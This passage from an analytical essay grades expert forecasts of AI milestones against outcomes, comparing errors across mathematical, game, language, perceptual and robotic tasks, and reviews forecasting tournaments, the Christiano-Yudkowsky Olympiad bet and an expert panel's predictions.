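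That match depends on which version of the question we use. The combined forecast for the essay was 2026, which makes it about three years early. If we keep Alexander's judgments of what AI had done but use the combined forecast for every milestone, at least eight came early and only three or four were overdue. But most of the 32 were not due yet, so they could count as early but not as overdue. Five were due by the end of 2022: poker, Angry Birds, StarCraft, laundry and sorting long lists of numbers. Alexander judged that AI had managed two of them, poker and sorting.

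He also shortened the task descriptions, which sometimes changed the standard. His table has AI folding laundry "as well as the best humans", but the survey asked for the quality and speed of the median clothing store employee, so a grader who used his wording would require a much better robot. His version of the 5 km race omits the requirement that the robot have two legs, so a car could win.

### How much the grader matters

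The two men compared their judgments before Alexander published, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Their final lists of achieved milestones differed only on the essay, but they had earlier disagreed about several others.

One was StarCraft II, a fast strategy game. The milestone was to beat the best players at least half the time, given only a video of the screen. In 2019 DeepMind's program AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players, but it did not reliably beat the champions and did not work from the screen image. Levermore at first counted the milestone as met, but changed his mind after Alexander objected. His first verdict is still defensible, because DeepMind had limited how fast AlphaStar could act. Without that limit, it might have beaten anyone, and the survey asked what a lab could do within a year if it tried.

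Levermore could not find an essay written entirely by AI that had earned high marks, and a teacher had rated two by ChatGPT as below average. Alexander thought that essays were one of the most obvious things ChatGPT could do. Levermore later accepted that a newer chatbot, Microsoft's Bing, was good enough. Counting the essay milestone as met would have raised the total to eleven and worsened the Brier score to 0.24.

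The dispute about sorting code was over the word "given". The survey described a system given only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of sorting. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts argued that large language models should not count, because they had trained on huge amounts of published code, including sorting programs. Levermore thought "given" referred to the information supplied with the task, not to the training. Stein-Perlman's reading is closer to what the researchers of 2016 probably had in mind, since writing a sorting routine after training on thousands of them is easier than working one out. If we reject this milestone, the score improves to about 0.19.

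The score can therefore range from 0.19 to 0.24, depending on single verdicts on the essay and the code. Levermore also tried stretching every forecast by a fifth, which changed the score by about as much.

### The repeat in 2022

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes a repeat of the survey conducted between June 12 and August 3, 2022. It covered the same 32 tasks, and 738 researchers from the same two conferences replied. Very few of them had also answered in 2016.

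By Alexander's count, which leaves out transcription and the video task because he had counted them as achieved when grading the 2016 survey, nine milestones came earlier than the 2022 respondents had forecast and none came later. None could have come later, because the earliest forecast date was 2024 and he was writing in 2023. But respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. Some of the nine had even happened before the survey. A poker program beat champions in 2019, for example, but the median respondent expected this in 2027.

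Respondents may have assumed that a task on the list could not have been done yet, and so interpreted it as something harder. Alexander therefore checked five milestones that he and his fellow judges credited to ChatGPT, which came out a few months after the survey closed. Respondents had expected these to take five, four, five, ten and nine years, so that assumption can't explain the whole error.

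Respondents also predicted the order of the tasks poorly. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon they expected AI to do each task and how soon it did, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relationship. This figure is rough because most of the tasks had no arrival date yet. Respondents again expected AI to master Angry Birds soonest, and it had still not beaten the best players.

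He explains the difference between the two surveys by saying that people pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, and pick much the same number whenever someone asks. Between 2016 and 2022 the median forecast date moved three years later, about half the shift expected if respondents had given the same number of years both times. When chatbots arrived, the answer "about six years" looked prescient if given in 2016 but foolish if given in 2022. If he is right, the good result for 2016 was partly luck. The later surveys support him to some extent. Of the 18 tasks for which Grace and colleagues compared forecasts with those of 2016, 15 had moved later and three earlier.

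The biggest changes in Alexander's figures were toward earlier dates. Publishable theorems moved from 2066 to 2037, and the Putnam contest from 2051 to 2027. All three robot tasks moved later: laundry from about 2021 to 2027, the race from 2026 to 2032, and LEGO by a year. These changes brought the forecasts closer to the order that Moravec's paradox implies, but in 2022 researchers still expected a robot to fold laundry ten years before a machine could produce publishable theorems.

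### The order researchers expected in 2023

The third survey, in October 2023, was much larger. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same paper, report inviting researchers who had published in six venues instead of two. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. They added seven tasks to the original 32, and about 250 people estimated a date for each task.

Respondents expected all but six of the 39 tasks to be feasible within ten years, including laundry and LEGO. These were the six:

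| Task (2023 survey) | Years until an even chance |
|---|---|
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 12 |
| Replicate a study from a leading machine learning conference | 12 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 17 |
| Carry out a machine learning study and write a publishable paper | 19 |
| Routinely find and prove theorems that top journals would publish | 22 |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 |

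Respondents expected AI to be able to wire a house five years before it could prove publishable theorems and ten years before it could solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, which are seven famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. Wiring a house is the only one of the six tasks that requires manual work.

Grace and colleagues asked some of the AI researchers they surveyed to name one of the last occupations that machines would be able to take over fully. Computer and mathematical work was the most common kind of answer, with 91, followed by the sciences with 77 and skilled medical work with 56. Management and the arts completed the top five, which included no building or repair trade. The respondents were computer scientists, who may see the difficulties of their own work more clearly than those of an electrician's work.

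This is direct evidence that the experts did not base their forecasts on Moravec's paradox. If they had, they would have expected AI to prove theorems well before it could install wiring. Most of their ordering is closer to how difficult people find the tasks, the kind of intuition Moravec and Minsky warned against.

Differences in standards cannot explain the whole order of the forecasts. The later date for theorems might reflect a higher standard, because the theorems have to satisfy top journals, while the laundry robot only has to match a typical shop employee. But two of the 2016 tasks allow a fairer comparison, because both are contests against the best people. Respondents expected a running robot to beat the fastest runners in about 12 years, and a machine to match the best Putnam entrants in 34 years.

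Some answers suggest that respondents did take physical work seriously. They expected machines to learn electrical wiring later than most writing and coding tasks. In 2023 they still expected all occupations to be automated about 70 years after machines could do every task. Grace and colleagues offer several explanations for this gap, one of which is that people may picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. That explanation fits poorly with the desk jobs that respondents named as the last to be automated.

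The order in which researchers expected the milestones also affects the forecast errors. In 2016 the forecasts averaged 8.6 years for the three robot tasks and 18.8 years for six clearly formal tasks (theorems, the Putnam, Go, poker and the two sorting tasks). Researchers thus expected the robot tasks about ten years before the formal ones, or four to five years before by the median, which is less affected by the two very late mathematics dates. The errors will therefore differ in the direction the paradox predicts even if machines master both kinds of task in the same year.

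## How the survey forecasts turned out, domain by domain

Most of the 32 tasks were not yet due when Levermore and Alexander graded the 2016 forecasts. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents expected 20 of the tasks to be feasible within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. There are now enough scorable forecasts, made by one group at one time, to compare errors across domains.

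The table below covers 20 of the 32 tasks. It leaves out near-duplicates, such as a second kind of factual question, and tasks whose status is hard to establish, such as recognizing an object after seeing one photograph. The forecast dates are the combined forecasts, counted from mid-2016. Because many outcomes are arguable, each task has a strict grade, based on the task's wording, and a lenient grade, which also counts results that achieve the main point of the task under somewhat different conditions.

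The error for an unmet milestone is measured only up to the last date for which there is good evidence. For instance, people were still better than machines at Angry Birds in June 2023, so that milestone is at least four years late and may be seven. "Not scored" means that a grade gives no usable date, and "not due" means that the milestone is open and its forecast date has not arrived.

| Domain | Task | Forecast date | Status | Error, lenient | Error, strict |
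|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Met in 2019 | −1 | −1 |
| Formal | Sort lists much longer than any in training | 2022 | Met in 2022 | 0 | 0 |
| Formal | Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | 2021, by models trained on published code | −3 | Not scored |
| Formal | Beat the best Go players after equal practice | 2034 | Open in 2023 | Not due | Not due |
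| Formal | Match the best Putnam entrants | 2050 | Met in 2025 | −25 | −25 |
| Formal | Routinely prove publishable theorems | 2059 | 2026, on questions people had posed | −33 | Not due |
| Formal (video game) | Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 2019 | Open in 2023, little attempted | Not scored | At least +4 |
| Formal (video game) | Beat the best StarCraft II players from the screen image | 2022 | Near the top in 2019, without using the screen image | −3 | At least +1 |
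| Formal (video game) | Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 2020, on the standard set of 57 | −5 | Not scored |
| Language | Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Met about 2024 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Language | Handle phone banking as well as human operators | 2024 | Open in 2025 | At least +1 | At least +1 |
| Language | Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | Met in 2022 | −4 | −4 |
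| Language | Write a high-grade school history essay | 2026 | Met in 2023 | −3 | −3 |
| Perceptual | Transcribe accented speech in noise | 2024 | Met in 2022 | −2 | −2 |
| Perceptual | Make a video of a scene from a new angle | 2028 | Met in 2021 | −7 | −7 |
| Physical | Fold laundry like a clothing store employee | 2022 | Good folding in 2026, speed not shown | +4 | At least +4 |
| Physical | Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 2024 | Open in 2025 | At least +1 | At least +1 |
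| Physical | Beat the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets | 2028 | Faster pace in 2026, in a race for robots | −2 | Not due |
| Creative | Compose a US Top 40 song | 2027 | Led a country download chart in 2025 | −2 | Not due |
| Creative | Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | Open | Not due | Not due |

### Contest problems and new theorems

The two largest errors are in mathematics. The Putnam contest gives undergraduates six hours to solve twelve problems worth a total of 120 points. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek announced that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 on the 2024 contest, in which the best student scored 90. Those problems had been public for almost a year, so the model's training data could have included solutions. A system from the startup Axiom then produced computer-checked proofs for all twelve new problems in the December 2025 contest,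 though it finished some of them after the six hours were over.

A grader who insisted on exam conditions might move the date to 2026, but that would change the error by only a year.

The theorem milestone, as Grace and colleagues worded it, requires a machine to come up with theorems fit for top journals and prove them "routinely and autonomously". Machines began to solve research problems in quantity during 2026. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a newsletter about AI forecasts, counted more than a dozen open questions that AI agents had settled by mid-August with formally verified proofs or counterexamples. In January its author had given AI about a 20% chance of producing a paper for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue by the end of the year. By August the author thought AI had beaten that forecast "in spirit", although several people objected that AI agents could not yet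 explain their research well enough to write the paper themselves.

In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The community that maintains Lean certified it the next day.

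The hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize problems. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents expected AI to solve a problem of that kind around 2050, later than any other task. It took three years, so the error is −24 years. The respondents had already seen ChatGPT and GPT-4, so unfamiliarity with large language models doesn't explain the error.

The amount of human help in this work varied. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until near the end. In October, an internal Claude model found the core of an algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Anthropic states in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that the model did this with no human input. In December, the company posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settled another old question, the invariant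 subspace problem. These results weaken the objection about writing papers.

They don't fully satisfy the last condition, because people had posed each question long before. The theorem milestone therefore counts as met in 2026, 33 years early, under the lenient grade, but remains open under the strict one. Even if a grader rejected every 2026 result, formal mathematics would be at worst on schedule, because the milestone isn't due until 2059.

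### Games with limits on practice

Games have a much more mixed record, although chess was the original example of something easy for computers. The respondents were most confident about Angry Birds, in which a player uses a catapult to knock down towers of blocks. Yet when Alexander graded the forecasts, Angry Birds was the only task whose outcome fell outside the experts' 90% confidence range.

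The Angry Birds miss is hard to interpret because the annual contest mostly attracted small university teams, while large labs worked on other games. The lenient grade therefore leaves this milestone out, and the strict grade counts it as late.

The grades for StarCraft II differ because of the survey's conditions. DeepMind's AlphaStar played nearly as well as the champions in 2019, three years before the forecast date, but it did not meet those conditions, and Alexander still counted the milestone as unmet in 2023.

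The older Atari games raise a similar problem. Another DeepMind program, Agent57, beat the human benchmark on a standard set of 57 games in 2020, five years ahead of the forecast. But the survey's milestone was "all Atari games", and the console had hundreds. Alexander did not count this milestone as met.

One task tested how efficiently a machine learns by requiring a program to beat the best Go players after practicing on only as many games as those players had. Grace and colleagues told respondents that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, and Lee Sedol perhaps 50,000 in his life. A program would have to learn from about one two-thousandth as much play as AlphaGo did. The combined forecast for this task is 2034, so it isn't late yet on the measure used here. People sometimes list it as late because respondents who gave a number of years chose a median of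 8.5, which would make it due around the start of 2025.

The games that machines mastered early, such as poker, allowed unlimited practice. Those they mastered late or have yet to master limited practice, limited what the machine could see, or required it to handle new levels. A more recent example fits this pattern. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence gave AI a 20% chance of playing Slay the Spire 2, a card game, as well as a top player with 50 hours of experience. By August, agents using software built for the game had won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one.

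General-purpose models do better at slower games that need less skill. In June 2026 Anthropic's Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which the author thought was not far from what a typical ten-year-old would need. The models seem to be weak at reaching expert standard with little practice, which is different from following exact rules.

### Laundry, LEGO and the road race

The survey had only three tasks for robots, and they had three different outcomes.

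Laundry is the best evidence that physical tasks are automated later than forecast, because companies have tried hard to automate it. 凤凰网科技's *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the firms now competing to build laundry robots, describes two earlier failures. The company behind Laundroid, a Japanese folding machine that cost $16,000, filed for bankruptcy in 2019. FoldiMate appeared several times at the CES electronics show but never reached customers. The newer firms have together raised billions of dollars, but in August 2026 some of their robots still took several minutes to fold one garment.

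Cloth is hard for robots to handle because it changes shape whenever they touch it. A robot can learn where to grip a bolt, but a shirt in a heap may be folded over itself in countless ways, and another shirt will bend differently. In Il Post's *Una cosa che i robot proprio non sanno fare* (2026), David Held, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, says the many possible folds are more of a challenge than the fabric itself. According to the article, people sometimes cite laundry as an example of Moravec's paradox. One newer method splits each fold into many small movements so the robot can correct itself as the cloth shifts.

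By late 2026 robots could fold clothes reliably in places they had not seen before. The American company Sunday put its robot Memo into 20 homes that autumn without retraining it for any of them. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) reports that Memo handled 1,860 garments in 121 sessions and worked without remote control 99.8% of the time. *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (IT之家, 2026) reports that the company had said in July that the robot succeeded more than 99% of the time with unfamiliar clothes in unfamiliar homes. These figures cover reliability, but they don't show that Memo meets the survey's other requirement, which was to fold as fast as a clothing store employee.

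*Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) gives a direct speed comparison for a simpler job. A machine from the French startup Gobano spent 18 hours in an industrial laundry picking white towels from a heap and folding them. It succeeded 99.5% of the time, but folded only 68 towels in the time a human worker would fold 100. The survey's standard is the median shop employee, who may well be slower than a laundry worker, so the robot could be working at more than 68% of that employee's speed. But shop staff fold sweaters and trousers, which vary in shape more than towels do.

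The laundry milestone was met about four years late under the lenient grade, which ignores speed and dates it to 2026. Under the strict grade it has not yet been met, so it is at least four years late. Few of the other doubtful cases have such similar results under both grades.

The LEGO milestone requires a robot to assemble any set from its instructions, without hardware designed for the purpose. In 2025 the startup Generalist AI showed two robot arms copying a small structure that a person had just built from a few bricks. This took precise handling, but a full set can have thousands of pieces, and the robot would also have to follow printed diagrams. The milestone was therefore still open in 2025, a year after its forecast date. Fewer companies have a reason to work on LEGO than on laundry, so the delay is weaker evidence of how hard the task is.

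Robots have done much better at running. On April 19, 2026, a two-legged robot from Honor, a Chinese smartphone maker, won a half-marathon for robots in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds (Associated Press, *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record*, 2026). The human record was 57 minutes and 20 seconds. The robot steered itself, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026).

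The survey asked about 5 km, so we have to convert:

50:26 ÷ 21.1 km × 5 km ≈ 11:57

Berihu Aregawi of Ethiopia ran 5 km on the road in 12:49 in 2021, then a world record. The robot averaged 52 seconds less per 5 km over a distance four times as long. In August another Honor robot ran 1,500 meters in 2:30.22, against a human record of 3:26, as Sun, Tao and colleagues (2026) reported in *Can humanoid robots move beyond the games?*.

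The lenient grade, two years early, seems closer to what the researchers meant, because the question was only what a lab could do within a year if it tried. A lab whose robot can run 21 km at this pace could presumably get one to run 5 km through a city. A strict grader can still object that the robots did not race the fastest people. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* points out that the August times came in special categories under conditions set for robots, so they don't replace the human records. In April, one robot fell at the starting line and another hit a barrier.

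This progress was sudden. Only six teams finished the first Beijing robot half-marathon in 2025, each taking more than two and a half hours, and operators had to guide the robots throughout, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). After those results, the forecast of 2028 might have seemed too optimistic.

Part of the improvement was mechanical. An Honor engineer quoted in Daily Sabah's *Humanoid robot outpaces humans in half-marathon Beijing race* credited legs about 95 centimeters long, modeled on those of outstanding athletes, and a powerful liquid-cooling system. A known course also varies less than a basket of clothes, so the race was the most predictable of the three physical tasks, and it was the only one robots achieved earlier than forecast.

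### Language, perception and creative work

Most of the language milestones came early or on time. Answering open-ended questions and writing the school essay came three or four years ahead of the combined forecast. The translation milestone, which required only the standard of a fluent amateur, came about on time. In the 2024 round of WMT, an annual contest for translation systems, the general-purpose model Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in the top group for nine of eleven language pairs.

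Phone banking is the exception. A system must handle calls, including one-off requests such as ordering a replacement card, as well as human operators do and without annoying customers more. In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia replaced 45 call center jobs with a voice bot, then reversed the decision in August after calls increased. One bank's failure doesn't prove that a leading lab would have failed, so the forecast error of at least one year is uncertain. The task is open-ended, though, because callers can ask for things nobody listed in advance.

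The two perceptual milestones came earlier than forecast, transcription by two years and making a video from a new angle by seven. Neither supports the idea, suggested by the paradox, that forecasters underestimate how hard it is for machines to see and hear, since that mistake would have made the milestones come late. However, there are only two of them, and one could count transcription as a language task instead.

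Most of the creative tasks haven't reached their forecast dates. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", a song by an AI act called Breaking Rust, reached first place on Billboard's chart of country song downloads. Few people still buy downloads, so a few thousand sales can be enough to top that chart. The US Top 40 is much harder to enter because it also counts streaming and radio play. The song milestone, forecast for 2027, was met two years early under the lenient grade and is still open under the strict one. The bestselling novel is forecast for 2049. In August 2026 Planned Obsolescence complained of "how poor AI agents' writing still is", though that was about research papers rather than fiction.

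### How much of the difference survives

A simple average that includes Putnam and the theorems would make the formal tasks look about ten years early on the lenient grade. That average is misleading because neither milestone could have counted as late yet. The next table therefore separates milestones due by the end of 2026 from those due later.

| Domain | Average error if due by 2026, lenient | Average error if due by 2026, strict | Dated 2027 or later, lenient | Dated 2027 or later, strict |
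|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, including video games | −2.4 (5 tasks) | At least +1.0 (4 tasks) | 2 early, 1 open | 1 early, 2 open |
| Language | At least −1.5 (4 tasks) | At least −1.5 (4 tasks) | None | None |
| Perceptual | −2 (1 task) | −2 (1 task) | 1 early | 1 early |
| Physical | At least +2.5 (2 tasks) | At least +2.5 (2 tasks) | 1 early | 1 open |
| Creative | None | None | 1 early, 1 open | 2 open |

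On the lenient grade, the physical tasks that were due came on average at least five years later, relative to forecast, than the formal ones. On the strict grade the gap shrinks to a year and a half, and that figure is unreliable because both averages are minimums. If Angry Birds, StarCraft and LEGO are all still open in December 2026, the average error would be at least +2.5 years for the formal tasks and at least +3 years for the physical ones, which is practically no difference.

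The clear advantage of formal tasks therefore comes from mathematics, and to a lesser extent from code and games with unlimited practice. Even the mathematical results are not independent surprises, because large language models account for the Putnam result and the theorems as well as the early essays, answers and Python code. If we count the arrival of these models as one unexpected event, the table contains far fewer surprises than negative numbers.

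We can also check the respondents' ten-year probabilities, which lets us include milestones with distant forecast dates without those dates dominating the result. The median chances for Python code, the Putnam and publishable theorems were 50%, 5% and 5%, so we would expect machines to meet 0.6 of the three. By December 2026 they had met all three on the lenient grade and one on the strict grade. The chances for laundry, LEGO and the race were 55%, 57.5% and 30%, so we would expect 1.4. Machines had met two on the lenient grade and none on the strict grade. They therefore did better than expected on the formal tasks on both grades, but on the physical tasks only on the lenient grade.

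These probabilities come from the version of the question that usually produced later forecasts, so they make the physical tasks look less overdue than the combined dates do. The answer also depends on whether two robots count as successes, one that folds well at an unknown speed and one that ran fast in the wrong kind of race.

The samples were also small. Grace and colleagues report 45 respondents for the Putnam forecast, 35 for LEGO, 30 for laundry, 28 for the race and 24 for StarCraft. Each respondent saw only a few randomly chosen tasks, so the forecasts compared in the table came mostly from different people.

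No large lab made a sustained attempt at Angry Birds or LEGO. If we leave them out for that reason, only two tasks remain in the physical domain. One came about two years early on the lenient grade, and the other is at least four years late. Two tasks are too few to show that physical milestones in general arrive late.

Comparing the race with the Putnam shows that the largest differences in error came from the forecast dates. Both tasks set machines against the best people. Respondents expected machines to win the race in 2028 and match the best Putnam competitors in 2050, 22 years later. Machines did both within about five months, between November 2025 and April 2026. The errors differ by 23 years because respondents had expected mathematics to take so much longer than running. The table would look much the same even if robots had not lagged behind mathematics software at all.

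Comparing the 2022 forecasts with the same outcomes confirms this. The dates below are the medians Alexander listed for both surveys. They all come from people who answered with a number of years, so the 2016 errors differ slightly from those in the main table. The outcomes are the lenient ones.

| Task | Reached | Error of 2016 forecast | Error of 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove publishable theorems | 2026 | −40 | −11 |
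| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2025 | −26 | −2 |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km | 2026 | 0 | −6 |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2026 | +4.5 | −1 |

Compared with the 2016 forecasts, the two mathematical tasks came 33 years early on average and the two physical ones about two years late, a gap of some 35 years. Compared with the 2022 forecasts, all four came early and the gap was three years, because respondents had moved the mathematical dates much earlier and the robot dates later. By those later forecasts, the running robot was a bigger surprise than the machine that matched the best Putnam entrants. On the strict grade, the laundry task has not yet been achieved, but the 2022 forecast gives it until 2027.

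## Forecasting tournaments, bets and expert panels since 2021

Grace and colleagues did not tie their respondents' pay to accuracy, so respondents lost nothing by answering carelessly. Since 2021 several groups have collected AI forecasts from people who stood to gain money or reputation by being right. Most of these groups also decided in advance what would count as success, which avoids disputes like the one over whether AlphaStar had mastered StarCraft II.

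### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, opened a forecasting contest on four benchmarks, which are standard tests with published scores. MATH contains problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from exams at high school to postgraduate level. The third tests whether a system can recognize actions in short videos, and the fourth tests whether it can classify small photographs altered to fool it.

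Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted what the best score on each benchmark would be at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. Hypermind typically pays forecasters under a proper scoring rule, which rewards them most, on average, for stating what they really believe.

For June 2022, the forecasters predicted scores of 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported actual scores of 50.3% and about 68%, both far out in the tails of the predicted distributions. The forecasters had expected MATH scores to pass 50% around 2025, so the forecast error was about −3 years. Video recognition improved somewhat faster than predicted, while the classification of altered photographs improved somewhat more slowly.

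The result on the formal benchmark surprised forecasters most, as the forecast claim implies, but their forecasts for the two perceptual benchmarks erred in opposite directions. Steinhardt grouped the results differently and thought forecasters had underestimated AI's general capabilities and overestimated its robustness to deliberate interference.

The MATH result also depended heavily on when Google released a paper. Google happened to publish the 50.3% score, from a model called Minerva, on the day the forecasts came due. A day earlier the record was about 7%, so the same forecast would have been slightly too optimistic.

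Hypermind's forecasters were not unusually bad. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores, and it gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% even by 2026. Steinhardt had also considered Hypermind's MATH forecasts aggressive. Hypermind's software limited how uncertain a forecaster could appear, which may have made the MMLU miss look worse. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 40% chance that his MMLU forecast would have covered the result without that limit.

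In July 2022, after Minerva's release, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. Steinhardt (2023) found in *AI forecasting two years in* that the MATH record of 69.6% fell slightly below the middle of his range and the MMLU record somewhat above it. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters got MATH roughly right the second time but again forecast far too low a score on MMLU. Most of the error in mathematics had disappeared within a year, once people had seen what a language model trained on mathematical text could do.

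### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity and try to change one another's minds. Some were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease. Others were superforecasters, who were picked for their accuracy in earlier tournaments and usually weren't specialists in the subject. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, which the organizers described in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

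The table shows the probabilities each group gave to results that AI later achieved. QuALITY is a reading comprehension test with long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
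| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were most surprised by the Olympiad result and least by the reading result. The superforecasters' order was nearly the same. This suggests that people underestimated progress on formal tasks more than on language tasks, though the difference between MATH and MMLU was small. The experts had given the reading result a 43.5% chance, so it was hardly a surprise. Large language models produced all four results, so the surprises are not independent.

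The superforecasters' error on MATH came partly from misjudging what AI could already do. In the first stage of the tournament they gave only a 5% chance to a score above 55% in 2024, although Minerva reached 50% at about the time they were answering. Steinhardt thought they had failed to foresee Minerva and that the experts may simply have heard about it. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts, but he still ranked them below the experts on AI benchmarks.

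Over all the tournament's resolved questions, however, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The rule had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events.

Of the tournament's resolved questions, those about climate were the closest to physical technology, and both groups were too optimistic about them. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 600,000 tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 320,000, but the machines removed about 10,000. The same forecasters were too cautious about software, so the pattern resembles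 the forecast claim. But the price of hydrogen depends on investment and energy costs, and is not evidence of whether a robot can handle objects.

### The Olympiad bet

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers known for their work on the dangers of advanced AI, had disagreed about the Olympiad before the tournament began. In November 2021, while arguing about how suddenly AI would improve, they looked for an event on which they would give different odds. Christiano recorded the terms of their bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold under contest conditions in any year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave gold at least a 16% chance, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%.

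They were betting credibility instead of money. Christiano measured the winner's gain in bits, using the ratio of the probabilities that the two men had given to what happened:

Gold: log₂(16% / 8%) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky

No gold: log₂(92% / 84%) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano

By this arithmetic, an observer who had trusted both men equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold medal. Christiano thought this was too large a change to base on one question that neither of them had studied carefully. He called the bet a test of an intuition about a field he had never worked in.

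In July 2025 experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano agreed that Yudkowsky had won. Neither model solved the sixth problem, which Christiano's rule identified as the hardest.

A commenter on Christiano's post had nearly described this result three years earlier. The commenter, who had served on the jury of a similar contest in Romania, argued that winning gold was much easier for a machine than solving the hardest problem, because many Olympiad problems yield to mechanical methods. In the 2015 contest, a program built for such methods might have earned 35 of the 42 points with no chance of solving the last problem. The 2025 models also scored 35, but they worked in ordinary language and were not specialized solvers of this type.

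*We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, argues that the medal itself revealed little. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Chen rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the sixth at 50, a level that only two other Olympiad problems had reached since 2000. In May, a Google model had already solved a problem rated 30, and the company's specialized program AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. None of the contest's problems fell in the range that would have shown whether the new models could do more. Epoch AI did credit the models with reliability, since each had one chance to submit its proofs and made no logical errors in the five solutions.

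This argument is convincing about how much people should have changed their minds in the summer of 2025, but it does not make the forecasts of 2021 and 2022 any more accurate. If, before July 2025, machines could already do most of what a gold medal required, people who had given gold a 2% or 8% chance had misjudged the pace of progress by slightly more than the contest date suggests.

Epoch AI also noticed that the models had trouble with the problem that was easiest for people, which was about lines covering a triangle of points. A person can see that removing one side of the triangle leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. Chen's solution dealt with this step in a sentence, while the models needed paragraphs of algebra.

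### Mathematics and driving in the expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began a larger project in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a monthly survey of prominent computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The panelists see background figures and exact rules for settling each question, and part of their pay depends on accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

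Two of the early questions allow a comparison between a formal task and a physical one. The first was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The institute put it to 277 experts and 58 superforecasters between August 18 and September 15, 2025, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the panel's summary of that survey. The median expert gave a 20.4% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and the median superforecaster gave 20.5% by 2030. If the experts' probability rises evenly between those years, it reaches 50% at

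2030 + 10 × (50 − 20.4) / (60 − 20.4) ≈ 2037.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November 2026, about 11 years earlier than forecast (an error of −11 years). The experts had disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the probability of a proof by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

Some of this error comes from the rules of the prize. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland notes that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication. He therefore gave 2027 only a 2% chance. A panelist who accounted for this delay would have given later dates than they would have for the proof itself. Even if we count from the end of 2028, roughly the earliest the Institute could accept a solution, the error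 is about −9 years.

The second question was about the share of US ride-hailing trips that cars would make without a driver. The share was 0.27% at the end of 2024. For 2030 the median expert predicted 20%, the median member of the public 12%, and the median superforecaster 8%. Mayland's method shows how much a small difference in assumptions matters. He assumed that the share would double every year:

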